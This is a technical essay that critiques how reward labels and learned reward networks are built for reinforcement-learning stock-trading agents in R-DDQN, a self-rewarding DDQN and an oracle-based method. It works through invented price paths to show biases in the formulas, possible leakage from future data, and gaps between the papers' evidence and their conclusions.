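A formula label is a number that a rule computes from prices. A judgement label records a person's opinion, such as a score for one trade or a choice between two trades. *Learning to Trade with Preferences*, for example, adapts programs that carry out large orders to a broker's preferences between whole sequences of trades, because such preferences can be hard to write as a reward. A demonstration label records what an expert did in a given situation, without a score.

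*R-DDQN* calls its examples expert demonstrations, but each one pairs a market state with three rewards, one each for buying, holding and selling. These rewards are formula labels, which anyone can recompute from the price history and the formula, so they add no knowledge beyond those two sources. A person's judgement might reflect unrecorded information, such as the investor's need for cash next spring.

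### Three formulas and one price path

Write $p_t$ for today's closing price and $r_{t+i}$ for the percentage change from today's close to the close $i$ days later:

$$r_{t+i} = 100 \times \frac{p_{t+i} - p_t}{p_t}.$$

Both papers use a label called Min-Max. Over the next $m$ days, $\text{maxR}$ is the highest of these changes, or zero if the price never closes above today's. Similarly, $\text{minR}$ is the lowest, or zero if the price never closes below today's. With $\text{POS}_t$ for the position (1 for long, 0 for flat, −1 for short) and $c$ for a constant, the self-rewarding paper prints the label as

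$$r_t^{\text{Min-Max}} = \begin{cases} \text{POS}_t \times \text{maxR} & \text{if maxR} > 0 \text{ or maxR} + \text{minR} > 0,\\ \text{POS}_t \times \text{minR} & \text{if minR} < 0 \text{ or maxR} + \text{minR} < 0,\\ c - (\text{maxR} - \text{minR}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

*R-DDQN* has the same three expressions but applies the one with the constant when the position is flat.

The self-rewarding paper adds two more labels. The short-term Sharpe ratio divides the mean of the next $k$ changes by their standard deviation:

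$$r_t^{\text{SSR}} = \text{POS}_t \times \frac{\text{mean}(r_{t+1}, \dots, r_{t+k})}{\text{std}(r_{t+1}, \dots, r_{t+k})}.$$

The Return label uses today's price and yesterday's:

$$r_t^{\text{Return}} = \text{POS}_t \times \frac{p_t - p_{t-1}}{p_{t-1}} \times 100.$$

Neither paper works through an example, so take an invented one. A share closed at 98 yesterday and at 100 today, and over the next five days it closes at 101, 103, 99, 96 and 95. Someone who buys today and sells five days later loses 5%. With $m = k = 5$, $\text{maxR}$ is 3 and $\text{minR}$ is −5, and the formulas give these labels:

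| Label | Buy | Hold | Sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Max, using the first line that applies | +3 | 0 | −3 |
| Min-Max, following the larger move | −5 | $c - 8$ (*R-DDQN*) | +5 |
| Short-term Sharpe ratio | −0.40 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Return | +2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |

The table assumes that buying means a long position, holding means a flat one and selling means a short one. An assumption like this is necessary because the states in both papers contain only prices and volumes, not the agent's position. But it doesn't match the trading rules in *R-DDQN*, where a hold signal keeps the account's current position and a buy signal from a short position only closes that position. A long agent that gets a hold signal would therefore receive the label for being out of the market while it remains fully exposed to the next price move.

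### Min-Max when prices rise and fall

Min-Max has two rows in the table because its printed conditions overlap. $\text{maxR}$ is never negative and $\text{minR}$ is never positive, so the conditions reduce to $\text{maxR} > 0$ for the first line and $\text{minR} < 0$ for the second. Both hold whenever the price closes above today's level on one day of the window and below it on another. This happens in about half of all five-day windows if daily moves are independent and equally likely to go up or down.

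A program that checks the lines in the printed order stops at the first one that applies. The reward for buying is then the best gain in the window, however far the price falls afterwards. For example, if the share price rises 1% and then drops to 10% below today's price, buying scores +1 and selling scores −1.

This reading favours buying even when the expected profit from buying is zero. Suppose a price starts at 100 and moves up or down by one point a day with equal odds. With $m = 3$ there are eight equally likely paths, and their labels for buying are 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, −1, −2 and −3. The average label is +0.25 for buying and −0.25 for selling, so an agent trained on these labels would learn to buy.

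The researchers probably meant "and" where the formula has "or". With that change, the label follows the larger of the two moves, and the average in the coin-toss market is zero. But the label is still calculated as if the exit were perfectly timed. On the invented path, the seller scores +5 whether or not it closes the position at 95, and it isn't penalized for the earlier rise to 103. A seller with a tight limit on losses might have had to exit at that point.

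Successive windows also overlap, so the labels can count one price move several times. Suppose a share stays at 100 for five days and closes at 105 on the sixth. With $m = 5$, buying has a label of +5 on each of the first five days. An agent that is long on all five days collects 25 points. If staying out scores zero, an agent that waits until the fifth day to buy collects 5 points for the same profit.

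The constant $c$ determines when staying out scores highest. In the *R-DDQN* version, staying out scores $c$ minus the range of prices in the window. If the price only rises, by $M$ percent, buying scores $M$ and staying out scores $c - M$, so buying scores higher only when $M$ is greater than $c/2$. With $c = 2$, the price must rise by more than 1%. On the invented path, staying out scores higher than selling if $c$ is above 13.

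In the self-rewarding paper's version, the line with the constant applies, as printed, only if the price closes at exactly today's level on every day of the window, which almost never happens. Otherwise, holding has a label of zero, because the flat position multiplies one of the two moves by zero, and either buying or selling has a positive label. Holding is then never the best action by these labels, even if the price is about to move by less than the cost of a trade.

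### A Sharpe ratio of running totals

An ordinary Sharpe ratio is calculated from separate returns, such as those of five successive days. The short-term version uses five cumulative returns, each measured from today's close. A steady rise makes these cumulative returns differ from one another, so the formula counts the rise itself as risk.

In one invented example, a share is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5% above its starting price on the next five days. In another, it is 3.0, 3.0, 3.1, 3.0 and 2.9% above. Both paths have a mean of 3%, but their standard deviations are 1.41 and 0.063. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives buying a label of 2.12 for the steady rise and 47.4 for the early jump. The label is about 22 times higher for the jump, even though that path ends 2.1 percentage points lower. A Sharpe ratio calculated from the daily returns, with a risk-free rate of zero, would instead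 be higher for the steady rise, at about 72 compared with 0.48 for the jump.

The size of the gain doesn't matter either. If the running total grows by the same amount $g$ each day, the mean is $g(k+1)/2$ and the standard deviation is $g\sqrt{(k^2-1)/12}$. Dividing one by the other removes $g$:

$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{std}} = \sqrt{\frac{3(k+1)}{k-1}} .$$

For $k = 5$ this is 2.12, whether the share gains 1% a day or 0.01%. At 0.01% a day, the trade would earn 0.05% in five days, while each transaction costs 0.3% in the experiments. The label is highest for a share that moves tomorrow and then stays almost still. If it stays exactly still, the standard deviation is zero and the formula has no finite value.

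A designer might choose this label to make an agent cautious. The ordinary ratio can penalise very large gains, but this version can penalise even a smooth, profitable trend, which most cautious investors would welcome.

### Credit for a move that has already happened

On the invented path, the Return label gives buying +2.04 because the share rose from 98 to 100 before the purchase. If $\text{POS}_t$ means the position that the agent held from yesterday to today, the label is the day's profit before costs, with the same timing as Moody and Saffell's profit reward, and it doesn't credit a purchase with an earlier rise.

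The training algorithm in *A Self-Rewarding Mechanism in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Trading Strategy Optimization* suggests a different meaning. It computes an expert reward for every action the agent could take at time $t$. Under this reading, buying after a rise and selling after a fall always score well, whatever the price does next. An agent whose state includes the last two closing prices could get the best label every day by trading in the direction of the latest move, so it would learn to follow trends without any evidence that they continue.

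The equation may have a wrong subscript, and the code may differ from it. If the equation used tomorrow's price and today's instead, the label for buying on the invented path would be +1, which is the profit from holding the share until tomorrow.

### The choices that remain

Someone still has to choose the horizons $m$ and $k$ and the constant $c$, and neither paper reports the values. *R-DDQN* recommends adjusting $m$ to suit short-term or long-term trends in a given share, so choosing $m$ means choosing a trading style. The choice of $m$ can also reverse a label. On the invented path with $m = 2$, the price only rises, so buying scores +3. With $m = 5$, buying scores −5 if the label follows the larger move.

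None of the formulas includes trading costs, although both papers deduct them when measuring the agent's profit. If a share peaks 0.4% above today's price, buying it gets a positive Min-Max label, even though buying and then selling it costs about 0.6%. In an extra test, *R-DDQN* charges short sellers a borrowing fee of 2% a year and margin costs of 0.5% per transaction. These charges make short selling less attractive than buying, but the label formula treats gains from both the same way.

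The labels take equally little account of risk. Min-Max produces the same label for an investor who would accept a 20% loss and one who would close the account after losing 5%. The short-term Sharpe ratio penalizes variation, but the designer can't adjust the strength of that penalty to suit the investor. *R-DDQN* lists objectives, risk preferences, transaction costs and liquidity among the things that make rewards hard to design by hand, but its label formula leaves most of them out.

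The researchers name their use of a single labelling rule as a limitation. They propose comparing different rules in future work, since the choice may affect performance. Someone would also have to choose a measure of success for that comparison.

### When hindsight is legitimate

Min-Max and the short-term Sharpe ratio use prices from days after the trade. This is legitimate in training because the agent chooses its actions from past data alone, and future prices are used only to score those choices. Even a plain profit reward for buying today depends on tomorrow's price. In the self-rewarding paper, the agent's data are prices and volumes from the last 20 days and 20 weeks.

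A day's Min-Max label uses later prices, so an agent given that label during testing would have information about where the price was going. *R-DDQN* avoids this by using the reward network only in training, so hindsight in the labels does not by itself invalidate the test results.

Future information can still leak into training through the last few labels. Both papers train on prices up to the end of 2020 and test from January 2021. With $m = 5$, the labels for the last five trading days of 2020 depend on prices in the test period. It would be safer to drop those days, though five days out of fourteen years can't matter much.

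The data preparation in *R-DDQN* is a larger concern. The researchers rescale the original data, "including both the training and testing sets", by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If they calculated them from the whole period, prices from 2021 and 2022 affected the agent's inputs throughout training. The description could instead mean that each set has its own mean and standard deviation. That would also give the agent information it couldn't have in live trading, because the average price for 2021–2022 isn't known until the end of 2022.

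Because the labels depend on hindsight, they also limit what a designer can do after training. The self-rewarding method compares the network's prediction with the expert label at every step, and its designers describe this as adjusting the reward in real time. The label is available at once in a historical simulation, but a live trader using Min-Max would have to wait $m$ days for it.

### An oracle that pays commission

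In *Robot See, Robot Do*, Goluža, Kovačević and colleagues (2024) also use an algorithm as the expert, but they call it an oracle and state that it has access to future prices. They prefer it to real experts to avoid human bias. Their agent trades futures (contracts to buy or sell something at a later date) on gold, crude oil and the S&P 500. It decides once a minute whether to hold a long position or none, and closes any position before the end of the day.

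The oracle finds the series of positions that would have earned the most after commission. It works forward through the prices and records, for each minute, the best return so far that ends with a long position and the best that ends flat. To update each return, it compares staying in the same position with switching from the other one, and it deducts the commission when a switch opens a long position. At the end, it traces the best choices backwards to recover that series.

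On the invented path, starting from today's price of 100 and with a commission of 1%, the oracle buys at once and sells at 103, for a gain of $(103 - 101)/101 = 2.0\%$. With a commission of 5%, it doesn't trade. Unlike the Min-Max labels, this plan is one that a trader with perfect foresight could have carried out, and it counts each price move only once. Like the constant $c$, the commission sets the smallest rise worth trading, but its meaning is plain, and an investor can check it against a broker's price list.

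Goluža and colleagues describe two earlier ways to use hindsight in trading. One adds a bonus to the agent's profit to encourage longer-term decisions. The other has an expert go long at the day's lowest price and short at its highest, and uses these actions to guide the agent's learning. Their own reward subtracts the oracle's profit from the agent's:

$$r_{t+1} = r_{t+1}^{\text{agent}} - r_{t+1}^{\text{oracle}} .$$

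Suppose the price goes from 100 to 101 while the oracle is long. Ignoring commission, a long agent scores $1 - 1 = 0$ and a flat agent scores $0 - 1 = -1$. The long agent scores 1 point more, as it would with profit alone. If the agent's trades don't move the price, the oracle earns the same amount whatever the agent does, so subtracting the oracle's profit lowers the value of every policy equally and can't change which one is best. Goluža and colleagues describe the oracle's profit as a baseline, a quantity subtracted from rewards to make learning less noisy. They also tried training an agent on the oracle's feedback alone, but it did so badly that they left its results out of their tables.

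The combined reward led to a higher Sharpe ratio than profit alone on all three contracts, for example 0.69 compared with 0.47 for gold. Both rewards rank policies identically when the agent's commission is the same, so the oracle's labels can't change the goal, and any real improvement must come from easier training or the choice of commission rates. Goluža and colleagues tried rates between 0.005% and 0.2% for both the oracle and the agent, and kept those that gave the highest return over three months of validation data. In the test, the agent paid 0.01%. A higher commission in training than in testing can change the goal, because the agent learns to trade less often than profit alone would justify.

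## How a reward network is trained on the labels, and what it can add

Both 2024 papers place a neural network between the label formula and the agent. The network takes recent prices and volumes and outputs a reward for each of three actions: buying, holding and selling. In *R-DDQN*, these rewards replace the formula while the agent trains. In the self-rewarding method, the agent receives either the network's reward or the formula's, whichever is higher. How the network changes the agent's goal depends on how the designer fits it and how its output is used in the agent's training. Most of these effects can be worked out from the printed equations, but neither paper measures them.

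### Double Q-learning

Q-learning overestimates future rewards because it uses the highest estimate for tomorrow, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose that buying, holding and selling tomorrow are all worth exactly zero, and that each estimate has an independent error spread evenly between −1 and 1. The highest of the three estimates then averages 0.5. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) gives the average for $m$ actions as $(m-1)/(m+1)$.

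Their remedy is to choose tomorrow's action with one set of estimates and value it with another. If the two sets have independent errors, the chosen action's value is correct on average. In the version for neural networks, the main network with parameters $\theta$ chooses the action. An older copy with parameters $\theta^-$, called the target network, values it:

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\, Q\big(s_{t+1},\, \arg\max_a Q(s_{t+1},a;\theta);\, \theta^-\big).$$

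The main network then adjusts its estimate for today towards $y_t$. The older copy shares some of the main network's errors, so the correction is only partial, as *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes it.

The remedy applies only to the second term of $y_t$, so an error in the reward $r_t$ goes straight into the target. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that raising all estimates by the same amount does no harm, because the agent still ranks its actions correctly. Errors do harm when they differ between actions or states, and the same is true of errors in a reward.

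### The frozen network in R-DDQN

*R-DDQN* first computes a label for each action on each training day. The softmax function then turns the three labels into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$\text{softmax}(r)_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}} .$$

Labels of +3 for buying, 0 for holding and −3 for selling become shares of 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%. The network's three outputs go through the same function, and the training minimises the cross-entropy between the two sets of shares,

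$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln \hat{p}_i ,$$

where $p_i$ comes from the labels and $\hat{p}_i$ from the network. For fixed $p_i$, this is lowest when the two sets match.

The designer freezes the trained network. The agent then learns by double Q-learning, with the network's output for the chosen action as $r_t$ and a discount factor of 0.9.

The researchers chose this loss because the labels fall into three actions, like the classes in a classification task. They credit it with helping the agent's training converge and improving its trades, but they don't compare it with squared error, the usual loss for predicting numbers.

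### A reward network that keeps learning

The self-rewarding algorithm, SRDDQN, trains the reward network and the agent together. On each simulated day the agent picks an action $a_t$, usually the one with the highest estimated value and sometimes a random one. The reward network predicts a reward for each of the three actions, written $r_t^s$, and the label formula computes three labels, $r_t^e$. The algorithm compares the two numbers for the action taken and keeps the whole set that contains the higher one:

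$$r_t^l = \begin{cases} r_t^s & \text{if } r_t^s[a_t] \ge r_t^e[a_t],\\ r_t^e & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The agent's reward is $r_t^l[a_t]$, the higher of the two. The algorithm stores this reward and the set $r_t^l$ in a memory that holds the latest 1,000 steps. It then draws a random batch of 32 steps from the memory. It uses the batch to update the agent's network towards the double Q-learning target and the reward network towards the stored $r_t^l$, with squared error as the loss.

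*A Self-Rewarding Mechanism in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Trading Strategy Optimization* gives two reasons for this design: fixed rewards are too inflexible to follow a changing market, and choosing the higher reward should steer the agent towards more profitable decisions while combining expert knowledge with the network's own predictions. The idea comes from language models that grade their own answers during training. One passage describes fitting the reward network to the expert labels, but the printed algorithm fits it to $r_t^l$, which is often the network's own earlier output.

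### A perfect fit gives the expected label

The simplest design to analyse is a network fitted by squared error to the labels alone and then frozen. The label $R$ for a given state and action varies, because similar price histories lead to different prices afterwards. For any prediction $f$,

$$E\big[(R-f)^2 \mid s,a\big] = \text{Var}(R \mid s,a) + \big(E[R \mid s,a] - f\big)^2 .$$

The first term doesn't depend on the prediction. The second is zero when $f(s,a) = E[R \mid s,a]$, so a perfectly fitted network outputs the expected label. If buying in some state earns a label of +3 half the time and −1 the other half, the network outputs +1.

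Replacing the labels with this network leaves the value of every policy unchanged:

$$J_f(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t E[R_t \mid s_t,a_t]\Big] = E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big] = J_R(\pi).$$

The middle step works because averaging within each group, and then across groups, gives the overall average. Every policy has the same value under the network as under the formula, so the best policy is also the same. If the formula omits trading costs, the network omits them too, however well it fits.

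This result rests on three assumptions. The network must learn the exact conditional average, which is impossible from a finite price history. The distribution of labels for a given state and action must also be the same at all times and under all policies. The price-taker assumption makes it the same under all policies, but whether it stays the same over time depends on the market.

The agent must also choose its actions from the same information that the network uses. Suppose the agent reads the news and the network doesn't. Buying is labelled +2 after good news and −2 after bad news, and good and bad news are equally common. The network outputs 0 for buying every day, so the agent gains nothing by reading the news. If the agent were trained on the original labels, it could learn to buy only after good news and average +1 a day. The agents in both papers use the same prices and volumes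 as their reward networks, so they avoid this problem.

Since the shared state also leaves out the agent's position, the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. The reward network already outputs that reward for each action, so a designer could skip Q-learning and take the action with the highest output. Neither paper reports this test, which would show whether Q-learning adds anything.

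### Less noise in training

A reward network that doesn't change the goal can still make it easier to learn, by replacing the result of one particular day with an average over similar days. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues tested this idea on simulated robots and video games in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They fitted a network to the observed rewards by minimizing squared error, then used its output in place of those rewards when training the agent's value estimate.

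The researchers added random noise to each reward on four robot tasks. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the strongest noise tested, the reward network improved the score on every task, by 25% to 494% of the gap between the best baseline and a random policy. With no added noise, it lowered the score on all four tasks, by 7.6% on average, presumably because the network introduces its own errors and there was little noise to remove. When the researchers instead replaced 70% of the rewards with zeros, the average score fell by 5.3%.

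Romoff and colleagues also derived when an estimated reward reduces noise in the target. The variance of the usual target is

$$\text{Var}(r_t) + \text{Var}(\gamma V(s_{t+1})) + 2\,\text{Cov}(r_t, \gamma V(s_{t+1})).$$

Replacing $r_t$ with an average over many samples removes $\text{Var}(r_t)$ and $2\,\text{Cov}(r_t, \gamma V(s_{t+1}))$ from the variance of the target. The variance therefore falls only if $\text{Var}(r_t) > -2\,\text{Cov}(r_t, \gamma V(s_{t+1}))$. If the reward and the discounted future value each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.8, their sum has a variance of $1 + 1 - 1.6 = 0.4$. Averaging the reward raises that variance to 1, so the target becomes noisier. Trading labels could have such a correlation. If the price jumps tomorrow, today's label for buying is high, but tomorrow's value estimate may be lower because less of the rise is left.

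*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024), which studies reward models for chatbots, shows that training on expected labels instead of noisy ones keeps the average loss the same and reduces a measure of how easily a model can fit random noise.

Noise dominates daily returns, so a reward network could help in trading by averaging it out, but it can average only across different days that resemble one another. Each day in a price history has only one set of later prices, whereas the robots received fresh noise every time they repeated an action. The self-rewarding experiments go through the same history 100 times, but the formula gives the same label for a given day and action each time.

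There are few of those. Suppose a share's daily return has a mean of 0.05% and a standard deviation of 1%. Over the roughly 3,500 trading days in the fourteen-year training period, the estimated mean has a standard error of about 0.017 percentage points. For a pattern that occurs on 100 of those days, the standard error is 0.1 percentage points, twice the mean.

The agent's own network also averages over similar days, since it too minimises squared error. A separate reward network reduces noise further only if it averages better, for example because it has more data. *R-DDQN* suggests training the reward network on many indices and shares. This would add information that a single share's history lacks, although the designer could also train the agent itself on those shares.

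The choice of network in the *R-DDQN* experiments works against noise reduction. The researchers compared three designs by classification accuracy, presumably the share of days on which the network and the labels rank the same action highest. Averaged over six indices and shares, the results were:

| Network | Accuracy on training days | Accuracy on test days |
|---|---|---|
| TimesNet | 89.9% | 69.1% |
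| PatchTST | 69.9% | 70.7% |
| DLinear | 69.5% | 71.3% |

TimesNet did best on the training days and worst on the test days. It was chosen because the reward network is used only during training. That makes sense if the network's job is to reproduce the formula on the training days. However, the gap of 21 percentage points between its training and test results suggests that TimesNet memorised many of the labels, including the luck in them. A network that memorised every label would give the agent the same rewards as the formula it was meant to replace.

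### How softmax shrinks large losses

The expected-label result does not apply to the loss in *R-DDQN*. For example, a state might have two actions, holding and buying. Holding always has a label of 0. Buying has a label of +1 with probability 0.95 and −50 with probability 0.05, so its expected label is $0.95 - 2.5 = -1.55$. A network trained perfectly with squared error would score buying at −1.55, so the agent would hold.

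The softmax function converts each day's labels before any averaging takes place. On a good day, buying gets a share of $e^1/(e^1+e^0) = 0.731$. On a bad day its share is practically zero. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's share equals the average of these, which is $0.95 \times 0.731 = 0.695$. The difference between the two outputs is then

$$f(\text{buy}) - f(\text{hold}) = \ln\frac{0.695}{0.305} \approx 0.82 .$$

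The network scores buying 0.82 higher than holding, so an agent trained on it learns to buy, even though buying loses an average of 1.55 by the label formula.

A share can't go below zero, and a label of −5 already brings it down to 0.7%. Making the loss larger than that has almost no further effect:

| Label on a bad day | Expected label for buying | Fitted score for buying, relative to holding |
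|---|---|---|
| −5 | +0.70 | 0.823 |
| −10 | +0.45 | 0.821 |
| −20 | −0.05 | 0.821 |
| −50 | −1.55 | 0.821 |

If the label for buying is +1 on good days, the network scores buying above holding as long as fewer than about 32% of days are bad, however large the losses on those days. It underweights rare large gains in the same way. If buying loses 1 on 95% of days and gains 50 on the rest, its expected label is +1.55, but the network scores it 0.82 below holding. Because of the loss function, the score reflects how often good and bad days occur more than it reflects the average label, which makes it a poor guide both for investors who want profit and for those who fear a crash.

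The units of the labels also affect the best policy, which they would not do with a profit formula or a squared-error network. *R-DDQN* uses percentages. Written as fractions, the same labels are 0.01 and −0.5, and the softmax function is nearly a straight line over that range. The fitted score for buying becomes −0.015, close to the expected label of −0.0155, and the agent holds. Dividing the labels by a large constant before applying softmax would therefore remove most of the distortion, but the differences between actions would become very small and harder to learn.

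*Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022), a paper on ranking search results, uses labels directly as weights in a cross-entropy loss. It shows that training on these labels is equivalent on average to training on their expected values. *R-DDQN* also uses cross-entropy, but loses this property because it first passes the labels through an exponential.

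Its loss has the same form as ListNet, an older method for ranking search results. Bruch (2019), in *An Alternative Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank*, defines ListNet for relevance labels that are zero or higher, so that setting has no equivalent of a trading loss of 50. Even with such labels, fitting them perfectly doesn't guarantee the best ranking. Ravikumar, Tewari and Yang (2011), in *On NDCG Consistency of Listwise Ranking Methods*, found that several common losses of this type are inconsistent with NDCG, the standard measure of ranking quality they stand in for.

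Memorising the training days would only partly undo the distortion. A network that could tell every day apart could in principle recover the exact differences between labels, including the −50. But the slope of the loss with respect to an output is the network's share minus the label's share. Bruch derives this for a closely related loss, and the slope has the same form for *R-DDQN*. Once the network gives buying a share of 0.1% on a bad day, its output for buying is about 7 below its output for holding. The slope is then only about 0.001, so further training changes the output very slowly. If training stops there, the agent receives an average reward of $0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 7 = 0.60$ for buying and still buys.

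The bounded slope limits the influence of extreme days. With squared error, a few such days can dominate the training, and some of them may result from errors in the data. A designer might accept a distorted reward in exchange for a more stable fit, but extreme losses are the most important labels for a reward that is supposed to control risk.

The loss also doesn't determine the overall level of the reward. Adding 10 to all three outputs on the same day doesn't change the shares, so the network can add any amount $c(s)$ that depends only on the state without changing the loss. If the state contains only prices and volumes, this doesn't affect the best policy, because a price taker passes through the same states whatever it does. If a designer added the position to the network's inputs, the network might score every action 2 points higher when the agent is long, which would give the agent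 a reason to stay long that doesn't come from the labels.

### What taking the higher reward adds

SRDDQN fits its network by squared error and so avoids the softmax problem, but its rule for combining labels and predictions creates a different one. Suppose the label for an action is $R$ and the prediction is $R + \sigma Z$, where $Z$ is a standard normal error with a mean of zero. The average of the higher one is

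$$E[\max(R,\, R + \sigma Z)] = R + \sigma E[\max(0,Z)] = R + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx R + 0.4\,\sigma .$$

The agent's reward is too high by an average of about 0.4 standard deviations of the prediction error. An action with a label of 1.0 and an error standard deviation of 0.2 gets an average reward of 1.08. An action with a label of 0.8 and an error standard deviation of 1.0 gets 1.20. The worse action gets the higher reward only because the network predicts its label less accurately.

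An equal bonus for every action would leave their ranking unchanged, but in SRDDQN the errors, and so the bonuses, probably differ between actions. Holding nearly always has a label of zero, which is easy to predict, so it gets almost no bonus. The labels for buying and selling depend on future prices, which are harder to predict, so both actions get a bonus. The bonus also grows with volatility, so the agent has the strongest incentive to take a position when the market is hardest to predict.

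This problem remains even if the network predicts the expected label exactly, because individual labels still fall above and below that value, and the rule replaces those below it with the prediction. In the example with two actions, the perfect prediction for buying is −1.55. The agent receives the label of +1 on good days, and the prediction of −1.55 instead of the label of −50 on bad days. The average reward is $0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 1.55 = 0.87$, so buying still scores above holding.

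This bias resembles the one that double Q-learning was designed to reduce, since both come from taking the highest of several uncertain numbers. *A Self-Rewarding Mechanism in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Trading Strategy Optimization* lists reduced overestimation among the benefits of its design. But double Q-learning corrects only the estimate of future value, so it doesn't correct the new bias, which is in the reward.

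Some reinforcement learning methods give uncertain actions a bonus so that the agent tries them and learns what they are worth. Van Hasselt and colleagues distinguish this from overestimation, which arises only after the update and can impede learning. A trading agent that is a price taker needs this bonus less, because the formula already computes labels for the actions the agent didn't take.

Recording the higher of the label and the prediction makes a trade look better without changing what it earns, though the researchers treat a higher reward as a sign of a better trade. A weighted average would also combine the two sources. If the prediction is correct on average, so is the weighted average, and bad days are penalised more than under the higher-reward rule.

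### Overestimates as training targets

The bias can also grow during training, because the reward network learns from the same selected rewards as the agent. For the action the agent takes, this corrects underestimates but not overestimates. Suppose the label for buying is 1.0 and the agent buys. If the network predicts 0.5, the label is higher and becomes the training target, so the prediction rises. If the network predicts 1.5, the prediction is higher and becomes its own target, so the error is zero and the update doesn't lower the prediction.

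In the example with two actions, suppose the agent buys every time the state occurs and the network's prediction for buying starts at 0. On good days the target is +1, so the prediction rises. On bad days the target is the prediction itself, so the prediction doesn't change. It therefore approaches +1, the highest label, instead of falling to the average label, −1.55. The agent then receives about +1 for buying even on crash days, when the label is −50.

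The memory can prolong an overestimate. If other examples lower the network's prediction for a state, the old, higher prediction stays in the memory for up to 1,000 steps, and training on any batch that includes it raises the network's prediction again.

Trying other actions partly corrects the overestimates. When the label for the action taken is higher than the prediction, the algorithm stores the labels for all three actions. For example, if the agent sells just before a crash and the label for selling is +50, the label of −50 for buying is stored too. When the prediction is higher, the algorithm uses all three predictions as targets instead, and the network learns nothing from that day's labels. How far overestimates grow therefore depends on how often, and on which days, the agent tries other actions.

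The paper's training curves don't establish that the reward network has learned the reward patterns in the market data, as the researchers conclude. The network's loss falls to nearly zero on the Dow Jones and Hang Seng indices, but the loss as printed measures the distance between the network's prediction and the target $r_t^l$. Whenever the prediction was higher than the expert label, that target is a copy of the prediction, so the loss can be small even if the predictions are far above the labels. The loss would also be low if the network had memorised the labels. Comparing the predictions with the expert labels alone, on days left out of training, would reveal both problems.

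## Trading results: learned against hand-written rewards

Both 2024 papers evaluate their reward networks mainly by the profits of the agents trained on them. Their headline comparisons are with older trading methods, which differ from the new agents in much more than the reward. Both papers also report a fairer comparison, in which the same agent is trained once on the label formula and once on the network fitted to that formula. The gains in this comparison are much smaller.

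### A reward network against its own formula

*R-DDQN* trained its agents on prices from 2007 to 2020 and tested them on 2021 and 2022, using three share indices and three US technology shares. It charged 0.3% per transaction, assumed no slippage and reported one result per agent on each dataset. The best older method on all six datasets was DQN-Vanilla, a deep Q-network with two layers. The formula agent in the table below has the same network and training method as the final agent, but its rewards come directly from the Min-Max formula.

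| Dataset | DQN-Vanilla | Formula agent | Reward-network agent | Final wealth, network ÷ formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hang Seng | 18.6% | 576.5% | 601.1% | 1.04 |
| Nasdaq | 32.0% | 709.0% | 790.0% | 1.10 |
| S&P 500 | 54.4% | 331.0% | 459.8% | 1.30 |
| Google | 185.1% | 1,424.9% | 1,502.3% | 1.05 |
| Microsoft | 150.6% | 563.3% | 944.3% | 1.57 |
| Intel | 82.0% | 984.5% | 1,136.7% | 1.14 |

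The percentages are cumulative returns, the total gain over the two years. On the Hang Seng index, 100 dollars would have grown to 119 with DQN-Vanilla, 677 with the formula and 701 with the reward network. Across the six datasets, the formula agent ended with 2.6 to 6.1 times as much money as DQN-Vanilla, and the reward network agent ended with 4% to 57% more than the formula agent.

The network agent also had the higher Sharpe ratio in all six tests, for example 4.81 against 4.51 on the Hang Seng and 5.42 against 4.22 on Microsoft. This consistency is better evidence than the gap in any single test. But the tests overlap, since all three companies belong to both US indices and all the tests cover the same two years.

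On the Hang Seng, the choice of network for the agent affected returns more than the learned reward did. With the formula as reward, an agent built on TimesNet gained 576.54%, compared with 417.00% for DLinear and 391.70% for PatchTST. The TimesNet figure matches the test result in the main comparison, so the researchers chose the agent's network on the test data. This choice doesn't obviously favour the learned reward, because they made it using the formula reward.

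The reward network matched the labels on 85% to 93% of training days and 64% to 72% of test days. Test accuracy near 70% may require no forecasting skill. If daily moves are independent and equally likely to go up or down, the price closes above today's level at least once in the next three days about 69% of the time, and in the next five days about 75% of the time. If the program checks the lines of the Min-Max formula in their printed order, buying has the highest label on all those days unless the constant $c$ is large, so a network that always ranked buying first would be about 70% accurate. If the labels follow the larger move instead, 70% would be extraordinary accuracy for a market forecast. The paper doesn't report how often each action had the highest label, which would show whether the network's accuracy required skill.

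### The claim that the network overcomes the formula's flaws

The researchers conclude that their network learned the formula's pattern of rewards and overcame its shortcomings. They base this on enlarged sections of price charts. Around day 338 of the Hang Seng test, the network agent bought near a low and sold at the next high, while the formula agent did nothing until about day 348. In part of the Microsoft chart, the two agents made almost opposite trades, and only the network agent's were profitable.

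Two agents trained on the same reward from different seeds could disagree in the same way. The charts also don't show any flaw in the formula that the network corrected. One known flaw is that the formula ignores trading costs, and an agent whose reward corrected for this would presumably trade less. The network agent traded less than the formula agent on three datasets and more on the other three, including the Hang Seng, where it made 117 trades to the formula agent's 98. The network could hardly have learned about costs, since it was trained only on prices, volumes and labels that ignore costs. It may still have helped by averaging out noise in the labels, but that would only make the formula easier to learn from, not correct it.

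The researchers also tested the network agent under different trading conditions. On the Hang Seng, it gained 601% under the original conditions, 1,188% without any costs, 366% with short-selling costs added, and 129% with short selling banned. On the Nasdaq, the gains were 790%, 1,100%, 492% and 154%, in the same order. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment with the formula agent, so the results don't show whether the network agent keeps its advantage under more realistic conditions.

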